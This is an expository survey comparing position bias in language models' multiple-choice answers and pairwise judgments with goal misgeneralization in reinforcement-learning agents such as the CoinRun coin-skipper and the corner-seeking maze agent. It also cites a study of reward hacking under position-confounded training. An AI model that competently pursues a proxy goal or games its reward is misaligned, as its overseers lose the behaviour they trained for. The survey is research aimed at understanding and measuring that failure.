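# Position shortcuts in language models compared with location goals in reinforcement-learning agents

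## Location goals in game-playing agents and what position means in a prompt

Position bias is any change in a language model's choice or accuracy that comes from order alone. For example, a model sometimes changes its answer to a multiple-choice question when the options are reordered. One possible cause is a position shortcut, a rule for picking an answer by its letter, its place in the list or its place in the whole text, regardless of its content.

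Reinforcement learning has a failure that looks similar to position shortcuts in language models. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, and a training algorithm adjusts it to earn more of a numerical reward. If the reward stays in one place throughout training, the agent may learn to go to that place and keep going there after an experimenter moves the reward. A location proxy is a learned target of this kind, a place that merely coincided with the rewarded object during training. How similar the two failures are depends on what the system follows (a letter, a place or a direction of movement) and on whether it pursues that thing or is only biased towards it.

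### The coin and the cheese

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level, must get past monsters and other obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the far right. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, using only the screen's pixels as input. They then tested it in new levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level.

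"Mostly" needs a baseline, because an agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a program that chose at random among three rightward moves without seeing the level got it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent's extra 3.63 points plausibly come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck, and they show it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. At least some of the missed coins were reachable, since a second agent, which the team trained further on moved-coin levels with their own proprietary algorithm, collected 71.70%.

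Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran a cleaner control in *Goal Misgeneralization* by making the coin invisible. Across 1,000 episodes, the agent trained on the usual layout earned nearly the same reward as before. An agent that steered by the coin would have earned less, so this one must have collected its coins by accident.

Koch and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes. An algorithm generated a new maze for each level, and during training the reward, a piece of cheese, was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent still went to the top right corner.

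The training reward fits the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level equally well, so the agent arguably made no mistake. Koch and colleagues grant this and say it is what makes the problem hard, because the biases of the network and the training algorithm, rather than the reward, determine which goal the agent learns.

The obvious remedy is to sometimes place the coin away from the end of the level during training. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin at a random spot in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels, and the higher the percentage, the less often the agent ran past the coin to the end. Even milder variation worked for Shah and colleagues, whose agent saw coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level during training but then collected them anywhere in it.

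The amount of variety needed seems to depend on the task. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, interpret the earlier CoinRun result as showing that placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels is enough. In their own maze, where the cheese was usually in the top left corner, standard training kept producing agents that sought the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. In a similar maze, where the cheese was usually on a dish and agents could learn to seek the dish instead, it was enough to separate the two in 1% of levels.

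Their theorem shows why a small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough. A level is distinguishing if an agent can do as well as possible at reaching the corner and still do badly at reaching the cheese. Suppose α is the share of such levels in training, and the reward is scaled so that each level is worth between 0 and 1. An agent that always heads for the corner loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops within some margin ε of the best score. If α is no bigger than ε, the corner-seeker counts as a fully trained agent. The theorem proves only that this is possible. In the original CoinRun, α was zero, so an agent could get a perfect training score while ignoring the coin.

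### A wrong goal or a lost skill

Koch and colleagues first called this an "objective robustness failure" but later adopted Shah and colleagues' term, "goal misgeneralization", which is still used. It describes an agent that, in new conditions, competently pursues something that only coincided with the intended goal in training.

In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal, whereas in an ordinary breakdown it loses its skill. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and accumulated negative reward, doing worse than an agent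 that stood still.

Koch and colleagues tried to quantify "pursuit" by scripting several kinds of path through a 20-by-20 grid and comparing two explanations of each. One was an agent heading for a particular square, and the other was a "device", a lookup table that turns whatever is directly ahead into a move. Paths that went efficiently to the old reward location were attributed to an agent with probability 0.9999, just like paths to the true reward. Random wandering that only ever joined a memorized route scored 0.0674. The test used only scripted paths, and Koch and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments. Still, it clarifies that a goal is worth talking about when it predicts the behaviour better than a list of reflexes does.

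In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested 108 agents, each trained to reach one or two kinds of coloured shape in a maze. The test mazes held pairs of objects, many of them new. A single score per object was enough to predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often, with 89.73% accuracy on pairs held out from the fitting. The agents had orderly preferences between objects even though their training did not require them.

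Shah and colleagues require only that the behaviour be consistent with some goal and that the system still be capable of the intended one. The network doesn't need to contain an explicit goal. They repeat in a post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, that their definition applies to any learning system, and one of their cases is a language model. They showed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer first asks for the unknown values. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher replied "What's 6?"

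A language model can therefore count as a case of goal misgeneralization. The problem is that a definition this broad also covers many other systems. Shah and colleagues include an image classifier that calls an animal a wolf because there is snow in the picture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish more narrowly between shortcut learning, which concerns shortcuts in what a system does, and goal misgeneralization, which emphasizes a shortcut in what it is trying to achieve. A language model that favours option A certainly has the first kind of shortcut, but it is harder to say whether it has anything like the second.

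### A place or a direction

Even CoinRun, a well-known example, is not a clear case of a location goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it as the textbook case and describes the agent as ignoring the coin and heading for the coin's original location. On that reading, the agent has a location proxy. But the agent may have learned only to move right, which would be an action proxy, a learned habit that needs no representation of a place. In ordinary levels both readings predict the same behavior, because moving right brings the agent to the end wall, which stops it.

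Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent's goal was to be at the wall or to move right. The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and it peaked as the agent came up against the wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. If the actor's goal was to be at the wall, it should have stopped there or come back after overshooting. Instead, it went through and kept moving right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall.

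In CoinRun, the critic had learned something like a location, while the actor, which controls behaviour, had learned to move right. Moving right is still a skilled habit, since the agent times its jumps and avoids monsters, but CoinRun is weaker evidence for location goals than people usually imply.

The maze is a better example of a location goal. Koch and colleagues originally classed it as an action proxy too, reasoning that going up and right is simple. But the route to the top right corner of an unfamiliar maze can run left or down for long stretches, and an agent that only preferred those two directions would get stuck in the first dead end. Something in the network must keep the corner influencing its choices even while the agent moves away. Researchers have looked for this mechanism inside a maze network, and their findings belong with the other studies of model internals.

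### What a language model receives

A language model has no screen and no corner. It receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the software has converted into numbers. A four-option question arrives as one such sequence: the question, then "A." and the first option, "B." and the second, and so on, usually ending with "Answer:". The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A common way to score the answer, as *Mind the Gap* (2025) sets out, is to look up the probabilities of the letters and take the largest:

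answer = the t in {A, B, C, D} with the highest P(t | S), where S is the whole prompt.

The "choice" is therefore a comparison of four numbers at the last step, and the result depends on which tokens the evaluator uses. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and "D" with a space in front is token 423. Switching between them changes accuracy by as much as 11% in the paper's tests, though no human reader would notice the difference.

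To answer this way, a model has to find the right option and then produce the symbol beside it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) calls this ability symbol binding and defines it by its result, an answer that doesn't depend on the order of the options. A model could fail at either step, by choosing the wrong content or by attaching the wrong letter to the right content.

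"Position" in a prompt can mean three things. The label is the symbol attached to an option, such as A. The slot is the option's place in the list, such as first or last, whatever its label. The context position is a passage's place in the whole input, counted from the start or the end. In the usual layout, the first option is labeled A, and the last is labeled D and is nearest the end of the prompt, so an ordinary test can't separate the effects of label, slot and context position.

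*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses a very easy example question, "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", with the options yellow, grey, blue and pink. Here are the answers that four rules would select under three layouts.

| Layout, in the order shown | Follow the content | Write "A" | Take the first option | Take the option nearest the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yellow, B grey, C blue, D pink | yellow (A) | yellow (A) | yellow (A) | pink (D) |
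| A pink, B grey, C blue, D yellow | yellow (D) | pink (A) | pink (A) | yellow (D) |
| D yellow, C grey, B blue, A pink | yellow (D) | pink (A) | yellow (D) | pink (A) |

In the first layout, a model that always writes "A" answers the question about corn correctly without using the content. The second layout is a swap test, which asks the same question with the contents moved to other slots. That model now answers incorrectly, but the test can't distinguish it from one that always takes the first option, and a model that always takes the last option now answers correctly. Only in the third layout, where the letters run backwards, do "write A" and "take the first option" give different answers, but there "write A" gives the same answer as "take the last option". Separating all four rules at once requires scrambling both the letters and the contents. With the options shown as B pink, D yellow,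 A grey, C blue, following the content gives yellow, writing "A" gives grey, taking the first option gives pink and taking the last gives blue.

Even "last" is ambiguous. The fourth option is no longer last if a fifth is added, and the last option is no longer near the end of the prompt if a long paragraph follows it. A position's reference frame is what it is measured from, which can be the start of the text, its end, the list, or some other word. The permeable wall in CoinRun similarly helped identify the reference frame by showing that the actor's "right" wasn't measured from the wall.

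Context position can affect accuracy even when labels and slots are held fixed. When the *Mind the Gap* experiments put the choices before the question, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a standard exam benchmark fell from 63.93% to 48.02%. Position alone doesn't explain this drop, because a model that processes text from left to right then has to process the options before the question.

Laya, a decision model, isolates the effect of an option's slot better than models that answer with letters, because its options have no labels. It reads the question and options in one pass, with a marker in front of each option, and gives each marker a score. In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) gave it 951 questions with the options in several orders, and for 25.8% of the questions the answer changed under at least one reordering. Laya's developers had already noted that five identical options received scores spread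 over 3.59 units. The part of the network that compares the options has no information about their order, so the effect must enter earlier, through the position codes that mark how far apart tokens are. In Laya's prompt, the first option is also next to the instruction, and the last is next to the text that Laya has to judge.

Khan and L then retrained the model in a layout that gives every option the same position codes and stops the options from attending to one another. The share of changed answers fell to 0.5%. It fell only to 7.2% when they retrained the model on the same data in the old layout with the options shuffled. A language model wrote and filtered the test questions, so the exact percentages may differ for human-written questions, but the gap between the two layouts is hard to explain without the position codes.

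### What the comparison has to show

A position shortcut should meet five conditions to count as the counterpart of a location goal. The first two are adapted from those Shah and colleagues set for their own examples.

1. The choice follows position when the content moves. This is the moved coin. For a language model it takes a swap test, and a second test that changes the letters if the claim is about a slot and not a label.
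2. Competence survives. The CoinRun agent kept dodging monsters. A model that falls back on the first option only when it can't work out the answer is doing something different, closer to guessing. Laya looks like this: its answers changed for 54% of the questions in the third where it was least confident and for 8% in the third where it was most confident. A one-letter answer also leaves little room to display skill on the way to a wrong target, so this condition is harder to check in language models than in games.
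3. The rule was learned from a coincidence. In CoinRun the experimenters arranged the coincidence themselves. Nobody controls the position statistics of the text that a large model learns from, so the best evidence comes from training experiments that do, such as *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), where the correct option always stood at A.
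4. It carries over to new tasks. The game agents faced new levels of the same game, which is a modest kind of transfer. Brown and Young found something stronger, that preferences from a first stage of training outlast a second stage with a different goal.
5. Something inside the model represents the position. Goal misgeneralization as Shah and colleagues define it doesn't need this, but a location proxy does, because without it there is only an action proxy. The internal evidence on multiple-choice questions includes *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), on which models settle on an option first and attach its letter later.

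Letter and slot preferences differ most on the fifth condition. A habit of writing "A" resembles the CoinRun actor's habit of moving right, because it is a preference for one output that the model could have without registering where any option is. Choosing the first option is closer to the maze agent's habit of heading for the corner. When the letters run backwards, a model with this habit has to find the option in the first slot and write the letter next to it, which is now "D".

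## Multiple-choice tests that move options and change their letters

*PageRecall* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about research papers. Its results are a small example of how the effects of an option's letter and position can be confused. On 50 questions, the system answered A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. It was 84% accurate, so it made eight mistakes, and at least 14 of its 22 D answers were correct. The others could come from a preference for the letter D or for its position in the list.

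To counter the problem, the developers asked each question three times, with the option texts in their original order, reversed and rotated, and took the majority answer. On a separate set of questions, this corrected two answers and raised accuracy from 85.4% to 90.2%. Because voting works against either cause, the improvement can't show which one was responsible.

### Five ways to rearrange a question

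The simplest design extends the swap test by rotating the texts under fixed letters. A question with the texts w, x, y, z is asked again with the order z, w, x, y, then y, z, w, x, and so on, until each text has appeared once under each letter. Like a single swap, this can show that something other than content influences the answer, but not whether it is the letter or the position.

Shuffling the letters while the option texts stay in place separates a preference for a letter from a preference for a slot. The four lines might now be labeled B, D, A, C, and over many questions A appears in every slot. The experimenter can then count the answers by letter and again by slot. A related test moves each option's letter and text together to a new slot.

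The experimenter can also remove the letters and have the model answer with the text of an option, so that the options differ only in content and slot. But this also removes the need to match a symbol to the choice, so it changes two things at once. Another option is to replace A, B, C and D with a mix of rare symbols, such as § and a Cyrillic letter. Such a set has no alphabetical order, and its symbols have rarely served as answers in the model's training text, so a preference that remains after the replacement isn't a preference for familiar letters.

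| Change | What still moves together | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate texts under fixed letters | label and slot | content from the other two |
| Shuffle letters over fixed texts | content and slot | label from the other two |
| Move each option with its letter | content and label | slot from the other two |
| Remove letters, then rotate texts | nothing, as there is no label | content from slot |
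| Use rare symbols, then shuffle them | content and slot | label from the other two, without familiar letters |

### Why one corrected answer proves little

Suppose a model gives each option a score and picks the highest. The right option gets 1.0 for its content, whichever option is labeled A gets 0.5, and whichever option comes first gets 0.8.

| Layout | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Choice |
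|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual letters | A, wrong: 1.3 | B, right: 1.0 | C, wrong: 0 | D, wrong: 0 | wrong |
| A and C exchanged | C, wrong: 0.8 | B, right: 1.0 | A, wrong: 0.5 | D, wrong: 0 | right |
| No letters | wrong: 0.8 | right: 1.0 | wrong: 0 | wrong: 0 | right |

In the usual layout, the model wrongly picks the first option, with 1.3 points. This mistake depends on both the bonus for the first slot and the bonus for the letter A, so removing either one corrects it. When the letter A moves to another wrong option, the model answers correctly, which could make the letter seem like the cause even though the first slot contributes more. If the experimenter had instead moved the whole first option, including its letter, to the third slot, the scores would be the same as in the second row, and the slot would seem like the cause.

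The same thing can happen over a whole test. Suppose the right answers are spread evenly over the four slots. With letters, this model gets every question right when the answer is at A and misses all the others. When the letters are removed, it gets every question right, so the bias seems to be gone even though the 0.8 for the first slot is still there.

Shuffling the letters is more informative. This model then errs only when a wrong option is both first and labeled A, so it scores 100% on questions whose answer is labeled A and 75% for each other letter. If the whole 1.3 had come from the letter, the scores would have stayed at 100% for A and 0% for the other letters. If it had all come from the slot, the score would have been 25% for every letter. Differences between letters that persist after shuffling are therefore evidence of a letter effect, and if the differences shrink, the slot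 is involved.

### Measures and their noise

Each of those percentages is a recall, which is how often the model picks a letter when that letter is correct. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, measure the bias by the standard deviation of the recalls. They prefer this to counting how often a model picks each letter, because the counts also depend on how often each letter is correct. In the example, the standard deviation is 43.3 points in the usual layout, 10.8 with shuffled letters and 0 without letters.

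The other common measure is the largest accuracy gap. The experimenter puts every right answer at A and records the model's accuracy, does the same for B, C and D, and subtracts the lowest accuracy from the highest.

Neither measure can be negative, so noise can only raise an unbiased model's result above zero. For an unbiased model with 70% accuracy and 250 questions per letter, each recall has a standard error of 2.9 points, so chance alone typically produces a spread of about 2 points and a gap of about 6 between the best and worst letters. With 3,500 questions per letter, these fall to about 0.6 and 1.6. Asking the same questions at every position reduces the noise further, because every position then gets the same hard questions.

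Random sampling, which many models use to produce text, also adds noise. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) ran 899 questions about teaching 20 times on each of eight models, and the least stable model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.43 points. When they moved the right answer through all four positions, some models did worse with the answer at D. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the letter from the effect of the position.

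Both measures also miss changes that cancel out. If reordering turns 10% of the answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. Such a model is unstable but doesn't favor any position. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), on the American law school admission test, therefore checks whether shuffling the options changes accuracy on the same questions and whether the model then chooses some letters more often than others.

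### Letter or slot

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models from 2023, mostly on MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Putting all the right answers at A raised the accuracy of Llama-30B, an open model from Meta, from 53.1% to 68.2%, and putting them at D lowered it to 41.2%. GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's chatbot model at the time, scored highest with the right answers at C (74.2%) and lowest with them at D (60.9%). When all the right answers were at A, the weaker Llama-30B scored higher than GPT-3.5-turbo.

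A further experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo was meant to separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its slot. The model's spread was 5.5 points in the usual layout, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. A preference for letters should produce this pattern, and 1.0 isn't far above what noise alone would give on a test of this size. But shuffling the letters also lowered accuracy from 67.2% to 63.9%. When a model is less sure of the content, a preference for a letter or slot sways it more easily, which could have hidden some shrinkage in the spread.

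Removing the letters reduced the spread on MMLU by an average of 6.4 points across all 20 models, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that the bias comes mainly from the letters. But Llama-30B's spread fell only from 8.5 to 7.0, and Llama-2-13B's rose from 7.5 to 9.6, perhaps because its letter and slot preferences had partly cancelled each other out. As the worked example shows, a bias that disappears when the letters are removed may still have been partly a slot preference.

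Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, ran a variant of the shuffling test on 11 models and found the results inconclusive, because the spread rose in some models and fell in others. They moved each option together with its letter, whereas Zheng and colleagues describe moving the letters over fixed texts. In both versions, the letter A can appear in any slot, so a pure letter preference should have left the spread roughly unchanged.

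They then replaced the letters with rare symbols and shuffled either the symbols or the texts. Every model still favored some symbols, but the size of the bias changed unpredictably. Part of this variation must be noise, since these tests used only about 300 questions from three subjects. With so few questions, an unbiased model with 35% accuracy would show a spread of around 4 points by chance. On the full benchmark, unfamiliar symbols lowered the accuracy of every model and increased the bias of most, so familiarity with A, B, C and D can't fully explain the bias.

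Later results are just as mixed. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) put the right answer in each of four slots for 400 legal questions and showed three models the options without the question. The models' bias was mainly tied to position and only secondarily to the letters, the reverse of the 2023 conclusion. This may not hold on ordinary tests, because hiding the question gives a model less content to go on. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had models write the questions themselves. They put the correct answer first more often when they wrote options without letters, so in that task the letters reduced a preference for the first slot.

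It is also unclear where these preferences come from, and nobody has identified a coincidence in training that explains them. Zheng and colleagues found that models in the same family don't consistently favor the same letter, as models trained on the same text should if they had simply learned that one letter is correct more often. In tests by Alzahrani and colleagues, the basic version of Llama-2-7B did best when all the correct answers were at A (66.4%), while the version trained further as a chatbot scored 30.8% there and did best at B (69.4%).

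### Dividing the preference out

For someone who only wants a fair score, the cause matters less. Zheng and colleagues propose a correction, PriDe, that estimates how much a model favors each letter before content comes in and then removes that preference. It assumes that the observed probability of a letter is a product of two parts:

P_observed(letter i, order I) = P_prior(i) × P_content(text at i in order I) / Z(I)

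Here P_prior is the model's preference for the letter, P_content is its judgment of the text, and Z(I) is whatever number makes the four probabilities add up to 1 in that order. The evaluator doesn't know either part but can rotate the texts until each one has stood under each letter. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over the four rotations gives

average log P_observed(i) = log P_prior(i) + average log P_content over all four texts − average log Z

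The last two terms are the same for every letter, because each text has appeared under every letter. Any difference between the averages for A and B must therefore come from the prior. Exponentiating the four averages and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives P_prior, without using information about which answers are correct. The evaluator can then correct a new answer by dividing the observed probability of each letter by its prior and rescaling again.

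The scores from the worked example can stand in for log-probabilities, up to a constant. Over the four rotations, A averages 1.3 plus a quarter of the content point, or 1.55, and the other letters average 0.25. The prior is therefore 55% for A and 15% for each other letter. When the right answer is at B, the model initially gives A 43.7% and B 32.4%. After division by the prior, A has 17.5% and B has 47.5%, so the model answers correctly.

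PriDe adds little computation because the prior is fairly stable from question to question. Zheng and colleagues estimate it on 5% of the questions, which they ask four times each, and ask the rest once, so the whole test takes 1.15 times the computation of the ordinary one. On ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, this reduced the spread by 5.6 points on average and raised accuracy by 1.3. Rotating the options in every question and averaging the results reduced the spread by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7, but took four times the computation of the ordinary test.

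The prior in the example corresponds to all 1.3 points, 0.5 for the letter plus 0.8 for the slot. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that PriDe can't separate the two effects, since A was first in every rotation. The method also assumes that the order of the options doesn't change how a model scores each text, but some evidence suggests that it does.

In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) measured how often models chose the wrong option closest in meaning to the right one. When that option could appear anywhere in the list, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, picked it at a rate of 42.2%. This is evidently a share of its wrong answers, since it got 67.8% of the questions right. When the two similar options were kept apart, the rate fell to 33.4%, while accuracy barely changed. The effect depends on which options are next to each other, so a fixed bonus for a letter or position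 cannot account for it.

The main purpose of SCOPE is to keep a model from gaining by its favorite position. First, the evaluator sends it thousands of prompts that ask it to pick one of several meaningless strings and records the share p of picks that goes to each slot. Then the right answers of the real test go into the slots with probabilities proportional to 1/p, so the least popular slot gets the most right answers. A model that answers purely by position will then be right with probability

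lucky rate = n / (1/p₁ + … + 1/pₙ)

for n options. The stated theorem is that this equals 1/n, but the proof only shows that it is at most 1/n, with equality for a model that has no preference. If a model picks four slots 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the time, its lucky rate is 19%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. Placing the answers evenly at random already gives exactly 25%, whatever the model prefers. SCOPE therefore overcorrects, and it makes a test harder for biased models. An extreme version shows by how much: when Jeong and colleagues put the right answers only in slots that Claude 3 Haiku rarely chose, its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3%.

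They also varied labels and order independently on the same model. Accuracy was 67.6% with neither change, 67.1% without labels, and 64.6% with the order randomized, but it fell to 23.8% with both changes. They take this as a sign that the model had relied on shortcuts. That is hard to believe, since a model that does well with either change alone should not drop to the level of guessing with both. A fault in matching the model's answers to the options seems likelier.

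### Dashes for labels

In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) label every option with a dash instead of a letter. The model reasons, then repeats the text of its chosen option, and a small second model matches that text to the option closest in meaning. Because the labels are identical, the model being tested can't favor one, and it still sees all the options together.

In one example, Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, reasoned to the right option and then gave the wrong letter. Anyone reading only the letter would have concluded that the model didn't know the answer. When dashes replaced the letters and the model wrote out its answer in full, its final choice matched its reasoning.

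Nowak and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions out of random words to find out whether the dashes or the full-text answers matter more. No model should score above 25% on these questions. They tested 13 open models with every combination of label (letters or dashes) and answer format (a letter or the option's full text). The answer format affected the bias more than the labels did. When the options were labeled with dashes but the model had to answer with a letter, several models scored far above 25%. With dashes and full-text answers, eight of the 13 averaged about 25%.

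This helps interpret the older experiments that removed the letters, because those also changed the form of the answer. Much of the apparent response to the letters on the page may arise when the model has to write a letter. The effect would then be closer to an action proxy than to a preference for anything in the list. But these nonsense questions came with five solved examples, and the right answers in the examples moved along with the one in the test question. The high scores therefore partly measure how well the models copy a pattern from the examples.

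On real benchmarks, the protocol cut the variance in accuracy across answer positions to about a third. The cleanest results are for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, because its examples stayed the same. Variance on GPQA fell by about half overall, and it fell in 9 of the 13 models. MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, showed no overall improvement (a ratio of 0.99). So position can still matter when no option has a distinctive label, particularly in a long list.

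### Size, examples, reasoning and language in 2026

The most comprehensive recent measurements are in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026). Li, Li and colleagues tested eight models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They asked all 14,042 MMLU questions four times, with the right answer at A, B, C and D in turn. The letters always ran from A at the top to D at the bottom, so the results don't separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. In a companion experiment, they moved facts around in long documents.

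The table shows the largest accuracy gap between positions, in percentage points. In the "direct" columns the model gives only a letter, and in the others the prompt asks it to think step by step first. With this many questions, noise accounts for less than a point.

| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
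| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685B) | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6T) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are much less biased holds when the smallest model is compared with the rest, but the trend is weak above 8 billion parameters. Averaged over the four columns, the gap is 20.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.4 for Qwen3-8B, 6.6 for Qwen3-235B and 4.4 for GPT-5.2. When the models answer directly without examples, Qwen3-235B has a larger gap than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 has a larger one than its predecessor.

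Solved examples in the prompt can make the gaps much larger. With five examples, Qwen3-1.7B lost 56.9 points when the right answers moved from A to B, and the gaps of Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.2 also grew by more than 8 points. GPT-5.2's gap grew from 3.6 to 8.1 points when the prompt included five examples of step-by-step reasoning, so the effect isn't confined to smaller models or direct answers.

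Asking for step-by-step reasoning without examples reduced the gap in six of the eight models. GPT-5.2 stayed at 3.6, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 1.6 to 3.4. In 2023, the same kind of prompt lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's spread only from 5.5 to 4.5, so newer models seem to benefit more. Li and colleagues also tested models with a "thinking" mode, which generates a long chain of reasoning before the answer, and describe them as nearly immune. For multiple-choice questions, the evidence for this comes from two DeepSeek models. One of them, DeepSeek-V4, already had little bias when only prompted to reason, and its accuracy fell in thinking mode.

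The low figures are for English. In four other languages, the team asked 1,425 questions per position and always prompted the models to reason. GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English, 20.8 in Chinese, 6.0 in both Arabic and Japanese, and 4.1 in Spanish. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.6 in Chinese and 29.5 in Arabic, while Qwen3-30B reached 27.5 in Japanese. Only DeepSeek-V4 stayed below 4 points in all five languages. Noise in a sample this size might produce a gap of about 2 points, but not 20. A simple lack of practice in the language doesn't explain the pattern well either, because the same model can be stable in one of the four languages and very unstable in another.

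### A goal or a tie-breaker

When reasoning shrinks a position effect, the underlying preference may be unchanged, even though the effect no longer looks much like the maze agent's preference for a corner. In the worked example, a first-placed A gets 1.3 points and the right content gets 1.0. If reasoning raises the content score to 1.5, the model answers correctly in every layout, even with the same bonuses for the letter and the slot.

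On this view, position adds a small, constant bias that decides the answer only when the content doesn't. A goal should have a different effect, because greater skill helps an agent reach its goal even when the goal is the wrong one. A more skilled CoinRun agent, for example, gets to the end of the level more reliably. If a language model had the goal of choosing the first slot, more reasoning should make it at least as good at choosing that slot, and it should choose it even on questions it can clearly answer correctly.

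Most of the evidence favors the tie-breaker explanation. Zheng and colleagues found that when PriDe changed an answer, the model had usually had low confidence in the original one, and the new answer had typically been among its top two. Laya, the decision model without letters, also changed its answers mostly where it was least confident. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to choose between pairs of scenarios in both orders. It counts a choice that flips with the order as roughly a 50–50 preference, because Mazeika and colleagues had found that order effects in such choices mainly indicate indifference.

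For Qwen3-1.7B, however, position did more than break ties and decided most direct answers. Moving the correct answer from A to B lowered its accuracy by 56.9 points, so on more than half of the questions it chose the right answer at A but missed it at B. Position mattered little when the examples showed reasoning and the model reasoned first, with a gap of 5.5 points.

The large models' small gaps are also weak evidence that they are less biased. MMLU is now easy for them, and when a model is sure of nearly every answer, a constant bias toward one position or letter rarely changes its choice. The same bias could change more answers on harder questions. A better test would compare small and large models on questions where they are equally unsure.

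Reasoning doesn't reduce position bias on questions without a right answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated position bias in economic choices for four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, with zero meaning no bias. When the models explained their reasoning first, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1, from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2. Reasoning also generally made the choices more deterministic, which may partly explain the larger estimates.

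Reasoning made the fourth model, Qwen 3, favor the opposite position, moving its estimate from 0.31 to −1.14. A fixed tie-breaker that always pushes toward the same position can't account for this reversal. The bias isn't much like a goal either, since an agent pursuing a place would not be expected to head for the opposite one after thinking about it.

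## Language-model judges shown the same two answers in both orders

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers to a request is better. They use the verdicts to rank models on leaderboards and to choose training examples for new models. These comparisons often have no answer key, but developers can still check the judge with a swap test, in which they get a verdict for each order of the answers. The order can't change which answer is better, so if the judge prefers a different answer after the swap, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong.

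If the judge has to pick a winner, each pair has three possible outcomes: the same answer wins twice, the first slot wins twice, or the second slot wins twice. If the judge may also declare a tie, it is inconsistent when it does so in only one of the two orders. Most prompts call the first answer "A" and the second "B", so the test can't distinguish a preference for a slot from one for a label.

### Reversals and noise

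A judge reverses its verdict when it picks the same slot in both orders. A high rate of reversals is evidence of a position preference only if the reversals favor one slot, because random choice also produces reversals. A judge that flips a coin picks the first slot twice for a quarter of all pairs and the second slot twice for another quarter. More generally, if a judge ignores the order and picks one particular answer with probability q each time, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2q(1 − q), and the conflicts split evenly between the slots.

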